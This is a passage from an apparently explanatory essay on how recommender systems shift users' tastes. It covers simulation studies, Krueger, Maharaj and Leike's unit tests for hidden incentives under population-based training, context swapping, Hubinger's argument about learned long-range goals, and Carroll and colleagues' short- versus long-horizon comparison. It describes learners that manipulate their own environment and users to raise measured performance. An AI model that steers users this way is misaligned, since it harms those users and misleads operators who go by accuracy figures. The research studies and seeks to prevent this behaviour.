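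The basic theory assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data, whatever people saw before. The two-genre user breaks that assumption, since their response to B depends on how often they have already seen it. The theory therefore fits quick reactions, such as clicking on whatever is at the top of the page, better than tastes that build up over months, although researchers have proposed extensions. Better methods may not stop systems from shifting users. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field's goal as finding algorithms whose models do well on the data those models induce. An algorithm that did this by finding the optimal point would act on the term that ordinary training leaves out.

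### Loops that run to extremes

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, did model tastes that build up. This is an early simulation study, from DeepMind. A user's interest in item $a$ at time $t$ is a number $\mu_t(a)$, where 0 means a 50% chance of a click, and larger values mean a higher chance. The team calls the user's interests *weakly degenerate* if their distance from the starting point,

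$$\lVert \mu_t - \mu_0 \rVert_2,$$

exceeds every bound at some time or other, and *strongly degenerate* if it goes to infinity and so never comes back for good. They proved that weak degeneracy needs very little. It is enough, roughly, that an item keeps being shown, that interest above some threshold always has some chance of rising, and that interest below it always has some chance of falling. Strong degeneracy also requires bounded steps and a steady average push outwards once interest is extreme.

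In the simulation, the system shows five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. A click on an item changes interest in it by $\delta$, and ignoring it changes interest by $-\delta$, where $\delta$ differs between items and lies between −0.01 and 0.01. Someone with an interest of 1 in an item whose $\delta$ is 0.01 clicks 73% of the time, so each showing raises their interest by about 0.005 on average. Once the interest has reached 3, they click 95% of the time and it grows at nearly the full 0.01 per showing. The team compared five policies, averaging over 30 runs:

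| Policy | How it picks items | Speed of degeneration |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal Oracle | Highest $\delta$, which maximises clicks in the long run | Fastest by far |
| Oracle | Highest current interest, known exactly | Second |
| Thompson sampling | Highest click rate in a random draw from what the record suggests | Third |
| UCB | Items never shown before, then the highest optimistic estimate of click rate | Fourth |
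| Random | At random | Slowest |

The Oracle is a next-item ranker with perfect predictions, and Thompson sampling and UCB are standard bandit algorithms. None of these three policies accounts for later clicks, yet all of them quickly narrowed both the feed and the user's strongest interests to the five most reinforced items. Planning sped up this narrowing but wasn't necessary for it. In a simulation in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), a short-horizon policy also moved users' preferences to one spot, though less than a long-horizon policy did.

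Adding random noise or enlarging the item pool does not reliably slow degeneration. A little noise in the Oracle's estimates made degeneration faster, because it helped the Oracle find items that reinforce themselves more quickly than the ones it originally favoured. More noise slowed degeneration again. Enlarging the fixed pool of items slowed the two bandits and the random policy, which had more to explore, but gave both Oracles faster-moving items to choose from.

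Adding new items continuously worked better. UCB and the random policy more or less stopped degenerating when the pool grew more slowly than linearly with time, though UCB kept a slight upward tilt. Thompson sampling needed linear growth, and the two Oracles degenerated at every growth rate tested. Jiang and colleagues recommend continuous random exploration with a pool that grows at least linearly, because a system can cap the number of times it shows each item only if it doesn't run out of items.

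The finding that a short-horizon policy produces extreme tastes depends on the assumption that clicking on an item increases interest in it. In a simpler model in the same paper, interest changes by $k\mu + b$ at each showing, where $\mu$ is the current interest. If $k$ is positive, interest runs to an extreme. If $k$ lies between −2 and 0, as for someone who tires of a genre, interest settles at $-b/k$ however the system chooses items. In the main simulation, about half of the items have a negative $\delta$, so a click lowers interest and ignoring the item raises it. Interest in those items is pulled back towards zero, so the paper is wrong to state that interest in every item runs to an extreme. The paper acknowledges that interests are hidden in practice and that it treats items as independent, so that interest in one never affects interest in another.

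Agarwal and Brown (2024), in *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*, describe two assumptions as widespread in models of adaptive preferences: recent choices count for more, and familiarity generally makes an item more attractive. In their model, the user picks one item from each menu, with probabilities that depend on earlier picks, so a menu affects both the present reward and all later choices. Under those assumptions, they found an algorithm that does nearly as well over time as almost any fixed mix of items, including mixes that no menu could have drawn from the user at the start. The algorithm can do this because it tracks how tastes respond. A short-horizon ranker would still change this user's tastes, but it would not choose menus for that purpose.

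### Behaviour that converges while tastes stay fixed

Users' logged choices can shift even when their preferences do not. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users whose preferences never change. Each user chooses one item per round and never the same item twice, and ten new items arrive every round. Users know nearly all of an item's value to them before choosing, but they favour items high on the list. They multiply each item's expected value by $n^{-0.8}$, where $n$ is its position, so the second item counts for 57% of its expected value and the tenth for 16%.

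The team compared four common methods with random recommendations and with an ideal system that knew each user's true values. The popularity method ranks items by how many people have chosen them. Content filtering matches items to a user's profile, social filtering uses friends' choices, and matrix factorisation infers hidden features of users and items from past choices. The team trained each system once, after 50 rounds, in one set of runs, and retrained it on all past data in every round after the tenth in another.

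To measure homogeneity, the team took pairs of similar users and divided the number of items both had chosen by the number that either had chosen. It compared this overlap with the overlap under ideal recommendations, since people with similar tastes ought to choose some of the same items. When the systems were trained only once, the overlap rose slightly and then returned to the ideal level. With repeated retraining, every method except random pushed the overlap above the ideal, and it kept rising without a matching gain in utility, the value users got from what they chose. Users who got less value tended to be those whose choices had converged most with their nearest neighbour's. When the team paired users at random instead, the popularity method homogenised them most. Content filtering homogenised them least, though still more than ideal recommendations did.

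The mechanism is the one in the sports example. Users choose an item more often when it is ranked high, the log records those choices as evidence of taste, and the next model ranks the item high again. These users would respond to a given list the same way at the end as at the beginning, so their preferences have not shifted under the definition used here. A platform that looked only at its logs could easily conclude that they had. The result depends on how strongly people favour the top of the list, but it doesn't require any theory of how tastes change. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues also reweighted the data to correct for what the system had shown, which raised utility and reduced homogeneity under repeated training.

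### Users who push back

Both of these early studies have users who never notice what the feed is doing to them. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, let users cut back when they see their opinions drifting. An opinion $x_k$ runs from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour). After a click on an item with position $u$, the next opinion is a weighted average of the user's original opinion, their latest one and the item:

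$$x_{k+1} = \alpha x_0 + \beta x_k + (1 - \alpha - \beta)\,u$$

If the user doesn't click, the item doesn't affect their opinion, which moves back towards $x_0$. In the experiments, $\alpha$ is 0.25 and $\beta$ is 0.2.

If someone starts at −1 and clicks on everything while the platform keeps recommending an item at 1, their opinion settles at 0.375, mildly in favour. With these parameters, a single click moves them from −1 to 0.1, from firm opposition to slight support. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh chose the parameter values for clarity and report that others give the same pattern, but the speed of the change is not an estimate of how fast real people change their minds.

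Their second platform policy repeats whichever recommendation has earned the highest reward so far, and tries a random one every 18 steps. The reward for a click is 1 minus a tenth of the distance between the item and the user's current opinion. This policy does not plan ahead, but it can keep repeating an item it happened to try early. Suppose the first random recommendation to the opponent, whose opinion starts at −1, is an item at 1. It earns 0.80, and its reward rises to about 0.94 as the user's opinion moves towards it. If the platform then tries an item at −0.5, that item earns only about 0.91, so the platform goes back to the item at 1. At the user's original opinion, the item at −0.5 would have earned 0.95, more than the 0.80 for the item at 1.

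Users can limit the drift by clicking less. In one policy, they steadily shorten their clicking periods until they stop, and their opinion returns to where it began. In an adaptive policy, they check their opinion and cut back only when it has moved further than they are willing to accept. In the long run, this keeps their opinion within that limit at each check, though it can exceed the limit in between. In the experiment with a fixed recommendation and a limit of 0.1, the adaptive users did best on a measure that rewards reading and penalises drift equally, while the platform earned most from users who clicked on everything. Users who care mostly about the content would do at least as well if they kept clicking.

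Social networks weaken this defence. The follow-up, *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025), models users who become less likely to click when their opinion drifts too far, and whose opinions are also influenced by their neighbours in a network. If the recommendations and the neighbours' opinions are both far enough from a user's original view, the probability of clicking falls to zero, and the recommender stops influencing that user directly. It can still influence the neighbours, who pass some of the change on. All of this assumes that people drift back towards their original opinion when they stop clicking, an assumption drawn from psychological work on adaptation. A user whose views stayed where the feed had left them would gain less by clicking less.

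Users can also form habits when the recommender learns nothing about the future. *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) modelled users as learners who combine habit with planning and can choose between healthy activities and social media. The recommender was a bandit that earned +1 when the user accepted a recommendation and −1 when they refused. Each type of user was simulated 200 times for 100,000 steps. When the system was built only to maximise engagement, most users for whom nearly all content was addictive ended up in addiction-like use, which the paper defines as choosing short-term rewards too often, not as a clinical diagnosis. Users for whom most content was not addictive gradually left the platform for healthier activities. The recommender had the same short horizon in both cases,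 so the difference came from the users.

The team then added a second bandit that earned its reward when users stayed away from the content. Addiction-like use fell, but many users eventually left. Updating both bandits after every interaction gave more stable results, with less addiction-like use and, according to the paper, no loss of engagement. Neither bandit had a longer horizon than the original. The improvement came from changing what the system was rewarded for. These results come from a simulation with invented users and four types of content, or sixteen in a check on a larger set.

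## The 2020 experiments on hidden incentives by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike

Refitting missed the best prediction in the sports example because it never compares the data that different predictions would bring about. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ran experiments in which part of the training does make that comparison. They tested whether short-horizon learners still behave like short-horizon learners once an outer process selects among them by results. Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues had raised the problem in a 2019 machine-learning workshop paper, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, a year before Perdomo and colleagues published their theory of performative prediction.

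### Shifts that a system causes in its own data

A distributional shift is a change over time in the data a model receives. If engineers train a model on summer data to predict car crashes, the first snow causes a shift that the model had no part in. An *auto-induced distributional shift* is one caused by an algorithm's own behaviour. A system that warns drivers of collisions causes this kind of shift whenever it works, because the drivers brake and the predicted crashes don't happen, and nobody would want to prevent that. A news recommender that makes its readers easier to predict also changes its own data, but its designers wanted better predictions about the readers they already had.

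Krueger and colleagues distinguish two forms of distributional shift. In *concept shift*, the same user comes to respond differently to the same items, so a preference shift is a concept shift. In *covariate shift*, the mix of users changes, even if no individual does. For example, a site that publishes inflammatory articles may attract people with extreme views and put off moderates. Both can make a click predictor more accurate, so an operator who sees accuracy rise can't tell from that figure whether the model has learned more about its readers, the readers have changed, or the unpredictable ones have left.

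Krueger, Maharaj and Leike use four terms to describe an incentive. The example in the right-hand column is an incentive to drive away users who are hard to predict.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The behaviour would raise measured performance | Some types of user are easier to predict than others |
| Hidden | The learner would not pick up the behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training | A ranker trains on single clicks and gets no data on who stopped visiting |
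| Revealed | The learner would pick it up, given enough capacity and training | An outer loop scores rankers after some of their users have left |
| Pursued | The learner actually does it | The ranker drives those users away |

A learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because it is too weak, because training was too short, or by chance, so the absence of manipulation in a large, messy system is poor evidence that the incentive is hidden. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two environments so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive its training revealed. They call these *unit tests*, after the small checks software engineers run on single components. In each, a learner can do better later by doing worse now, and it passes if it does not take that opportunity.

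### Copying the best learners over the worst

The outer loop in most of the experiments is population-based training (PBT), a method that *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) introduced for tuning neural networks. Several learners train side by side in the ordinary way. After a set number of steps, called the interval, the outer loop scores all the learners, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and makes small random changes to every learner's hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that ordinary training doesn't change. Ordinary training then resumes until the next round of copying.

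Many outer loops tune only the learners' settings. Population-based training (PBT) also copies their parameters, and does so many times in a single run. If one learner happens to have changed its surroundings to its own advantage, PBT can spread that learner's behaviour directly. Krueger and colleagues chose PBT partly because these two features give the outer loop an unusually strong influence on how the learners turn out.

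In both tests, PBT scored each learner by its loss or reward on the final step of the interval. The team did not change what the learners were trained on.

### A wrong prediction that pays off later

In the supervised test, the learner has no inputs. At each step it predicts two numbers, which the environment draws from normal distributions:

$$y_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\; s\,\sigma^2), \qquad y_2 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\; 1)$$

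The second entry in each bracket is the variance, and $s$ is a hidden state that is either 0 or 1. The loss is squared error. $y_1$ and $y_2$ both average 0 in either state, so the best prediction for each at the present step is always 0. But the learner's prediction for $y_2$ determines the next state. If it is above 0.5, the next $s$ is 0, and $y_1$ will then be exactly 0. Otherwise the next $s$ is 1, and $y_1$ will vary.

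A learner that always predicts 0 for both $y_1$ and $y_2$ has an expected loss of $\sigma^2 + 1$ per step, the sum of the two errors. If it keeps its second prediction just above 0.5, the error on $y_2$ rises immediately from 1 to about 1.25, but the error on $y_1$ disappears from the next step on. The deliberately wrong prediction therefore gives a lower loss over time whenever $\sigma^2$ is greater than 0.25.

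Ordinary gradient training can't find this, because each update uses only the error on the current step, which always pulls the second prediction back towards 0. With a learning rate of 0.01, a prediction of 0.6 shrinks by 2% per step on average and falls below 0.5 within about ten steps. Plain learners passed the test, but learners often failed it when the team added population-based training (PBT) with a large population.

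The team expected larger populations and shorter PBT intervals to raise the failure rate, and both did. A larger population is more likely to contain an outlier that does unusually well by changing its environment, and PBT then makes copies of it. Shorter intervals give PBT more chances to act. Going by the arithmetic above, they may also raise the failure rate by leaving gradient training less time to undo the wrong prediction before PBT copies it.

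### A game against one's past self

The reinforcement learning test is based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the test, the learner's own previous action takes the place of the other player's choice.

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
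|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 1/2 to the present reward and takes 1 from the next. A learner that always defects gets −1/2 at every step, and one that always cooperates gets 0. Cooperating earns more discounted reward when the discount factor γ is above 0.5, close to the threshold of 0.54 in the two-genre example. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, so a learner that behaves as intended will defect. Despite its benign name, cooperating here represents something a designer might want to prevent, which is giving up reward now to put the environment in a better state for later.

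Each learner was a single number that set its probability of defecting. It trained with REINFORCE, which adjusts the probability of each action according to the reward that follows. At γ = 0, only the reward on that step counts. A learner failed if it cooperated more often than it defected.

Plain REINFORCE almost never failed. Failures were common with PBT and populations of 100 or 1,000, again especially at short intervals. The team also ran versions in which cooperating carried no penalty or brought an immediate reward, as baselines to separate a systematic tendency to cooperate from ordinary training noise.

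Learners failed even when PBT made its selection after every step, using only that step's reward, so an outer loop that looks further ahead than the learners doesn't seem to explain all the failures.

### What one step's reward reveals about the past

The reward on a single step depends on the previous action as well as the current one. Suppose a learner cooperates with a fixed probability $p$ at every step. Its expected reward on any one step is

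$$p - \tfrac{1}{2}p - \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}p - \tfrac{1}{2},$$

where the first term comes from having cooperated last time and the second from cooperating now. The more it cooperates, the higher it scores, even though on every one of those steps it would have got 1/2 more by defecting. REINFORCE compares two actions that follow the same past. PBT compares different learners, and their pasts differ.

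Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate at first. The learners do not train individually, and the only update is copying between them after every step. One of them then switches to defecting. The paper follows the example for two steps. The table extends it under the same rule until the population stops changing, with one learner overwritten at each step and ties going to the lowest-numbered learner.

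| Step | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3–5 | What PBT does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies 1 over 2 |
| 2 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies 2 over 1, which changes nothing |
| 3 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator over 1 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator over 1, which changes nothing |
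| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator over 2 |
| 6 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, −1 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator over 2, which changes nothing |
| 7 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | |

An agent that defects gains for only one step in each environment, because after that the state it faces is its own previous action. Cooperation therefore survives, even though the selection rule never adds up rewards over time.

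The team proposed that PBT reveals the incentive both by optimising over a longer time scale and by picking up the correlation between a learner's present policy and its past actions. They tested each explanation with an algorithm that had only that property. To isolate the longer time scale, they replaced PBT with a second copy of REINFORCE as the outer loop and trained it on the total reward over the last $T$ steps. It produced cooperation only when $T$ was greater than 1. This also shows that the failures are not specific to PBT.

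The correlation affects how we measure the horizon of an outer loop on a real platform. If a company gives two rankers separate groups of users for three months and then compares one day's clicks, the comparison reflects three months of changes in those users. An A/B test can therefore act as an outer loop with a long horizon even if it uses a short-term measure.

The failures were most common under conditions that are unusual for PBT. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* recommends copying only after enough steps for significant gradient-based learning. Long intervals let gradient training push the learner back towards what earns immediate reward. Platforms usually train on enormous logs between comparisons, which should wipe out a parameter value that survived because of its later effects. But gradient training never changes some settings, such as the weights in X's scoring formula.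 If a company chose those by their long-run results, the choice would survive every retraining.

### Q-learning with no weight on the future

To isolate the correlation, Krueger and colleagues used Q-learning with γ = 0 and no outer loop. Q-learning is a reinforcement learning method that estimates the value of each action. The agent takes the action with the higher estimate, except on one step in ten, when it explores. In this test it does not observe its own previous action, so it keeps just two estimates, each the average reward from that action so far.

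If both previous actions were equally common, defecting would give an average reward of 0 and cooperating −1/2, so the agent would learn to defect. But an agent that usually takes its preferred action usually repeats its previous action. Most of its defections follow defections and give −1/2, while most of its cooperations follow cooperations and give 0, so the averages no longer compare the two actions in the same situation.

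In three of the five runs that the team plotted, cooperation stayed at around 80–90%. In runs like these, both estimates hovered around −0.07, which implies a similar share of cooperation. An average of −0.07 for defecting means that 43% of defections came straight after a cooperation, and the same average for cooperating means that 7% of cooperations came straight after a defection. An agent must switch into defection as often as it switches out, give or take one, so 43% of the number of defections must equal 7% of the number of cooperations, which makes about 86% of all actions cooperative.

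The estimates for cooperating and defecting stay close together because favoring either action narrows its lead over the other. After a run of cooperation, an exploratory defection earns 1/2, which raises the estimate for defecting. If that estimate becomes the higher one, the agent starts to defect regularly, gets −1/2 each time after the first, and the estimate falls again.

To get this result, the experimenters gave the agent an invented memory of a defection with a reward of −1/2 and set the starting state to "cooperated last time". Without this kind of start, the agent always learned to defect. With it, 10 of 30 runs ended in mostly cooperative behaviour, including the three above. The effect still appeared in runs of 50,000 steps instead of 3,000, though the team had no proof that it lasts for ever. The experiment is good evidence that setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee short-sighted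 behaviour, but it is weak evidence of how often that setting would fail to produce it in practice.

It also depends on the agent not observing the state. An agent that could see its previous action would estimate the two rows of the reward table separately, and defecting is better by 1/2 in both. Recommenders are more like the agent in the experiment because they don't observe users' interests directly, as Kasirzadeh and Evans stressed in their example of Alice and Bob.

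Studies of collusion between algorithms have found a similar effect with two learners. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) simulated pairs of Q-learners in prisoner's dilemmas, with 100 runs for each of several payoffs. The learners had no memory of past play and defecting was always the better single move, yet they cooperated much of the time when the payoff for joint cooperation was high. Cooperation came in cycles, and a learner's estimate of the value of defecting dropped almost immediately after it switched to defecting. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) describes a proof by Banchio and Mantegazza that such cycles arise at moderate rates of exploration and disappear above a threshold, which is higher when cooperation is more attractive. These learners played each other, not their own past selves, so neither study replicates the 2020 result,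 but both make it less likely that the result came only from an odd starting point.

### A news site whose readers change by design

Krueger and colleagues then moved from tests to a simulated news site, the one with ten types of user and ten types of article that Farquhar's team later reused. At each step a user of type $x$ arrives, with a probability that depends on that type's loyalty $g_x$. The recommender puts an article of type $\hat{y}$ at the top, and the user clicks on an article according to the type's interests $W_x$, a list of ten numbers. The simulation then updates both:

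$$g_x \leftarrow g_x + 0.03\,W_{x,\hat{y}}, \qquad W_{x,\hat{y}} \leftarrow W_{x,\hat{y}} + 0.003$$

It also rescales the interests of that type so that their squares add up to 1. Loyalty therefore rises when users' interest in the top article is positive and falls when it is negative. Interest in the top article's topic always rises relative to the others. The team based this rule on the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to find a claim more believable if they have seen it before.

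Loyalty can change the audience quickly. A user type interested only in the topic shown at the top gains 0.03 in loyalty per visit. After 100 such visits, it is about 20 times as likely to arrive as a type that started with the same loyalty and gained none.

Each recommender was a small neural network trained by supervised learning to predict which article the user would click. Twenty recommenders learned at once, each with its own copy of the same starting population of users. In the condition with population-based training (PBT), copies of the most accurate recommenders replaced the least accurate every 10 steps, but PBT did not change any of their settings. The team ran 20 trials with PBT and 20 without, using the same random seeds for both.

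With PBT, accuracy rose faster, and both users' interests and the mix of user types changed faster. Interests also ended up further from where they began, and after a few hundred steps the user base typically consisted of a single type. The team ran the trials to that point to check that the extra change was not just temporary.

The update rules make interests drift and the audience change whichever way the learners train. The experiment showed that selecting learners by accuracy, as PBT does, speeds up both shifts and makes the shift in interests larger. The simplest alternative explanation is that PBT makes recommenders more accurate, and accuracy by itself speeds up drift. The team partly addressed this by comparing learners at the same level of accuracy. Above 60%, the PBT learners had caused more shift of both kinds than plain ones, but at low accuracy they had caused less. Krueger and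 colleagues concluded that only fairly strong learners can take advantage of the incentive.

Comparing learners with the same accuracy isn't a clean control, because accuracy is partly a result of the shift in users' interests, and narrower interests are easier to predict. Farquhar and colleagues' later experiment gives firmer evidence that selection, and not just better prediction, causes part of the drift. When the selection score stopped rewarding drift, drift slowed while accuracy barely changed.

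The 60% figure deserves little weight. If accuracy means the share of clicks that the model predicts correctly, the click rule in the paper's appendix can't produce such a value. The squares of a user's interests add up to 1, which gives the user's favourite among ten topics a click probability of about 24% at most, so the code presumably scales the interests in some way that the appendix leaves out. The pattern also held only when the types of user started out roughly equal in number and loyalty changed faster than interests. The team conjectured that the outer loop benefits only if interests change smoothly enough, because a change in interests makes a learner's existing predictions wrong. They call the model an extremely crude representation of reality, and they did not use data from real readers to estimate how fast loyalty and interests change.

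### Rotating the learners

The team proposed a remedy, *context swapping*, that breaks the link between a learner and the environment it has changed. With $N$ learners and $N$ copies of the environment, each learner moves to another copy after every step. If $N$ is larger than the interval between selections, no learner returns to the same copy within that interval. A learner that cooperates still gives up immediate reward, but the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. This raises a rival's score, so the cooperator is less likely to be among the best.

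In both unit tests, context swapping brought the failures down to nearly the level of plain training. In the Q-learning experiment, it kept every run from becoming mostly cooperative. The main exception was a population of 10 learners with selection after every step, where learners still cooperated as much as 20% of the time.

Context swapping didn't work on the simulated news site. Combined with population-based training (PBT), it had no significant effect on how quickly or how far users shifted, and without PBT it mainly made the recommenders learn worse. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit that environment, because the 20 user populations become different from one another and the best recommendations for one stop being the best for another. A learner that keeps moving between populations has to predict clicks for users whom other learners have influenced.

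A platform could try something similar to context swapping by randomly reassigning its users among competing rankers every day, so that no ranker kept the users it had influenced. Even if that worked, it would only remove the advantage that one ranker gains over another by influencing its users. Every ranker would still change users as a side effect of showing them things, and users would carry those changes to the next ranker. Context swapping also assumes that the copies of the environment don't influence one another, which is doubtful for people who share posts and talk to each other.

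### Whether online learning is enough

Some people argue that a short-horizon system will learn to change its users even without an outer loop if it keeps training on new data as it arrives, a practice called online learning. X trains Phoenix this way. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP. He described a YouTube recommender that changes viewers' opinions so that they are easier to satisfy later. He said training could encourage this "just by the fact that you're doing this online learning over many steps".

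Online learning is enough to make the incentive *present*, because earlier recommendations affect later losses, but training does not necessarily reveal it. In the two unit tests, the plain learners trained continuously in environments where their own outputs changed the next step, and they passed. The Q-learning agent was the only learner to fail without an outer loop. It failed because its averages mixed different situations, and only after a specially arranged start.

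Filan raised the same difficulty in the interview. He asked how gradient descent could ever produce a system whose goals concern events after an update, since those events haven't happened when the update is made. Hubinger answered that this is a question of generalisation. If training produces a model whose goal is to find red things, and the model later discovers red things in other episodes (separate stretches of training), he expects it to pursue those too. Limiting the goal to the present episode would take an extra distinction, and gradient descent creates no pressure to learn one that made no difference during training. He called the argument very hand-wavy and the question open.

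The unit tests can't settle that dispute, since their learners consist of one or two numbers, too few to represent a goal. Hubinger's scenario requires a model that contains an objective and searches for ways to achieve it. In 2021 he guessed that most systems then in use were not like that, and he thought supervised learning was less likely than reinforcement learning to produce such models.

A next-item ranker is also unlikely to learn to steer users because its network only estimates click probabilities. To steer users, it would have to overestimate the appeal of items that change them, and training on the next log of clicks would correct those overestimates. The correction is weak where the distortion barely increases the prediction error, for instance between two videos with nearly equal chances of a click. In that case, gradient training would do little to remove a bias towards the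 video that changes the viewer, but it wouldn't create one either.

Hubinger made a separate point about population-based training, which selects for good performance across many episodes and so explicitly favours models that make users easier to satisfy. He cited Krueger and colleagues, whose experiments support this. An engineer can check for an outer loop like this by looking at how a company chooses its models, but would have to examine the network itself to find out whether it contains a long-range goal.

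A later post by a member of the 2020 team, *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, proposes using the game against one's past self on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, but reports no results. It explains that the test evaluates learning algorithms, not finished models, so someone has to convey the goal to an existing model. Its preferred method is to fine-tune the model on the game with γ = 0 and see whether it cooperates. A commenter replied that a model might plan ahead only because it was imitating people who do.

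The same limit applies to a recommender, since running a finished ranker through the game would reveal little about whether its training rewarded changing users. A useful test would put the whole training process, including the step where the company picks the winning model, into an environment where changing the user is rewarded only later. It appears that no platform has published such a test and no independent team has published a full rerun of the two original experiments.

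## A simulation that compares short-horizon and long-horizon recommenders on the same users

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike compared training with and without an outer loop. A more direct way to test how the horizon affects users is to train one learning algorithm twice on the same users, once with no weight on the future and once with nearly full weight. Carroll and colleagues simulated this in their 2022 paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. The simulation is a small-scale version of the situation that Stuart Russell, one of the paper's four authors, described in *Human Compatible*.

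### Tastes as directions on a circle

Each simulated user has a taste that points in some direction on a circle, and every item has a direction too. When a user with taste $u$ picks item $x$, the engagement is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if the item matches the taste exactly, 0 if the two are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. The recommender shows a *slate*, a mix in which each direction has some share, and the user has to pick one item from it. The probability of picking an item is

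$$P(x) \propto s(x)\, e^{\beta \cos(x-u)},$$

where $s(x)$ is the share of the slate in that direction and $\beta$ sets how closely picks follow taste. At $\beta = 0$ users pick at random from whatever the slate contains. At a high $\beta$ they nearly always pick something close to their taste.

$\beta$ varies around the circle, with a peak of 1 at 80° and a higher peak of 4 at 270°. If a slate contains every direction in equal shares, the rule gives an average engagement per step of about 0.45 for a user at 80° and about 0.86 for a user at 270°. If the slate is centred on the user's own taste with a standard deviation of 60°, the figures are about 0.74 and 0.89. People at 270° are the easiest to please because their picks are the least random. Russell attributed the same property to people with extreme political views.

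Tastes change after every step. The user first forms an expectation of future slates by cubing the shares in the slate they have just seen and rescaling them. Cubing exaggerates, so a direction with twice the share of another seems eight times as common, and a bell-shaped slate with a spread of 60° leads the user to expect one with a spread of about 35°. The user then moves to a new taste $u'$, and is more likely to adopt tastes with a high value of

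$$V(u') = \mathbb{E}\big[\,0.9\cos(x-u) + 0.1\cos(x-u')\,\big],$$

where $x$ is an item the user expects to end up with. Nine-tenths of the weight goes to how well that item would suit the present taste and one-tenth to how well it would suit the new one. Users therefore drift towards tastes that they expect the feed to serve well. Carroll and colleagues adapted this rule from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. It differs from the rule in the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, where interest in an item moved according to whether the user clicked on it. Here the slate moves the user's taste whatever they pick from it.

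All users start near 130°, with a standard deviation of 20°. That is 50° from the weaker peak and 140° from the stronger one.

### One algorithm, two discount factors

Both recommenders learned with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common reinforcement learning method that limits how much the policy changes in each update. Each could choose among six slates centred on different directions. They had the same network, memory of past interactions and running estimates of the user's taste. The only difference was the discount factor, which was 0 for the short-horizon recommender and 0.99 for the long-horizon one.

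The recommenders receive estimates of the user's current taste, so the confusion that affected Krueger's Q-learning agent at a discount factor of 0 is much less likely. Tastes also change only after the user has made a pick, so a recommender can't gain from changing them within a single step, as it could in the panda sequence. Any change in taste that the short-horizon recommender caused was therefore very probably a side effect.

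Total engagement per user was 7.49 with the long-horizon recommender, 31% more than the 5.71 with the short-horizon one. Both figures are averages over 1,000 simulated trajectories, with standard errors below 0.1. These errors reflect variation among simulated users but not between training runs.

Both recommenders moved users' tastes towards the same region of the circle. The long-horizon recommender moved them far from where they started and concentrated them tightly, apparently around the 270° peak. The short-horizon recommender had the same effect, but it was much weaker. When Carroll and colleagues used a recommender that showed random slates instead, tastes stayed more spread out and drifted the other way, towards the weaker peak.

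Carroll and colleagues don't isolate the cause of the short-horizon drift, but the rules of the simulation suggest one. Any slate that concentrates on one part of the circle leads users to expect more of the same, and they adjust to it. With only six slates available, the best slate for a user is rarely centred on that user's taste, so it pulls the taste towards its centre. The next slate is then chosen for the shifted taste. An accurate ranker can narrow its users' interests through a similar feedback loop, without any planning.

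### Judging a feed by tastes the user no longer has

Engagement alone can't reveal a problem, because it can be high even when the user's taste has changed completely. Carroll and colleagues therefore also scored the same picks by the tastes users would have after a *safe shift*, their term for a change in taste that they are willing to trust. One safe shift is no change, so they judged each pick by the user's initial taste. The other is the change that would have happened under random slates, which they call *natural preference shifts*.

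For either kind, they measured how far a recommender had moved its users by the engagement that depends on the move:

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\cos(x_t - u_t) - \cos(x_t - u_t^{\text{safe}})\big]$$

Here $u_t$ is the user's taste under the recommender at step $t$, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is their taste under the safe shift. If a user enjoys today's feed but would have disliked it a month ago, $D$ is large.

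The items that users picked from the short-horizon recommender scored 1.99 by the users' initial tastes, and those from the long-horizon recommender scored −0.08. By the tastes that users would have had under random slates, the scores were 2.01 and −1.09. Subtracting these scores from total engagement gives $D$, which is 3.72 for the short-horizon recommender and 7.57 for the long-horizon one when measured against initial tastes, and 3.70 and 8.58 when measured against tastes under random slates. Removing future engagement from the training objective therefore cut the measured shift by a little more than half.

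That result supports a moderate version of the short-horizon objection. A recommender changes users much less when its training cannot act on the gain from changing them. But almost half the shift remains, and someone who objects to the shift itself will not be much reassured that training did not reward it.

### Penalising the shift

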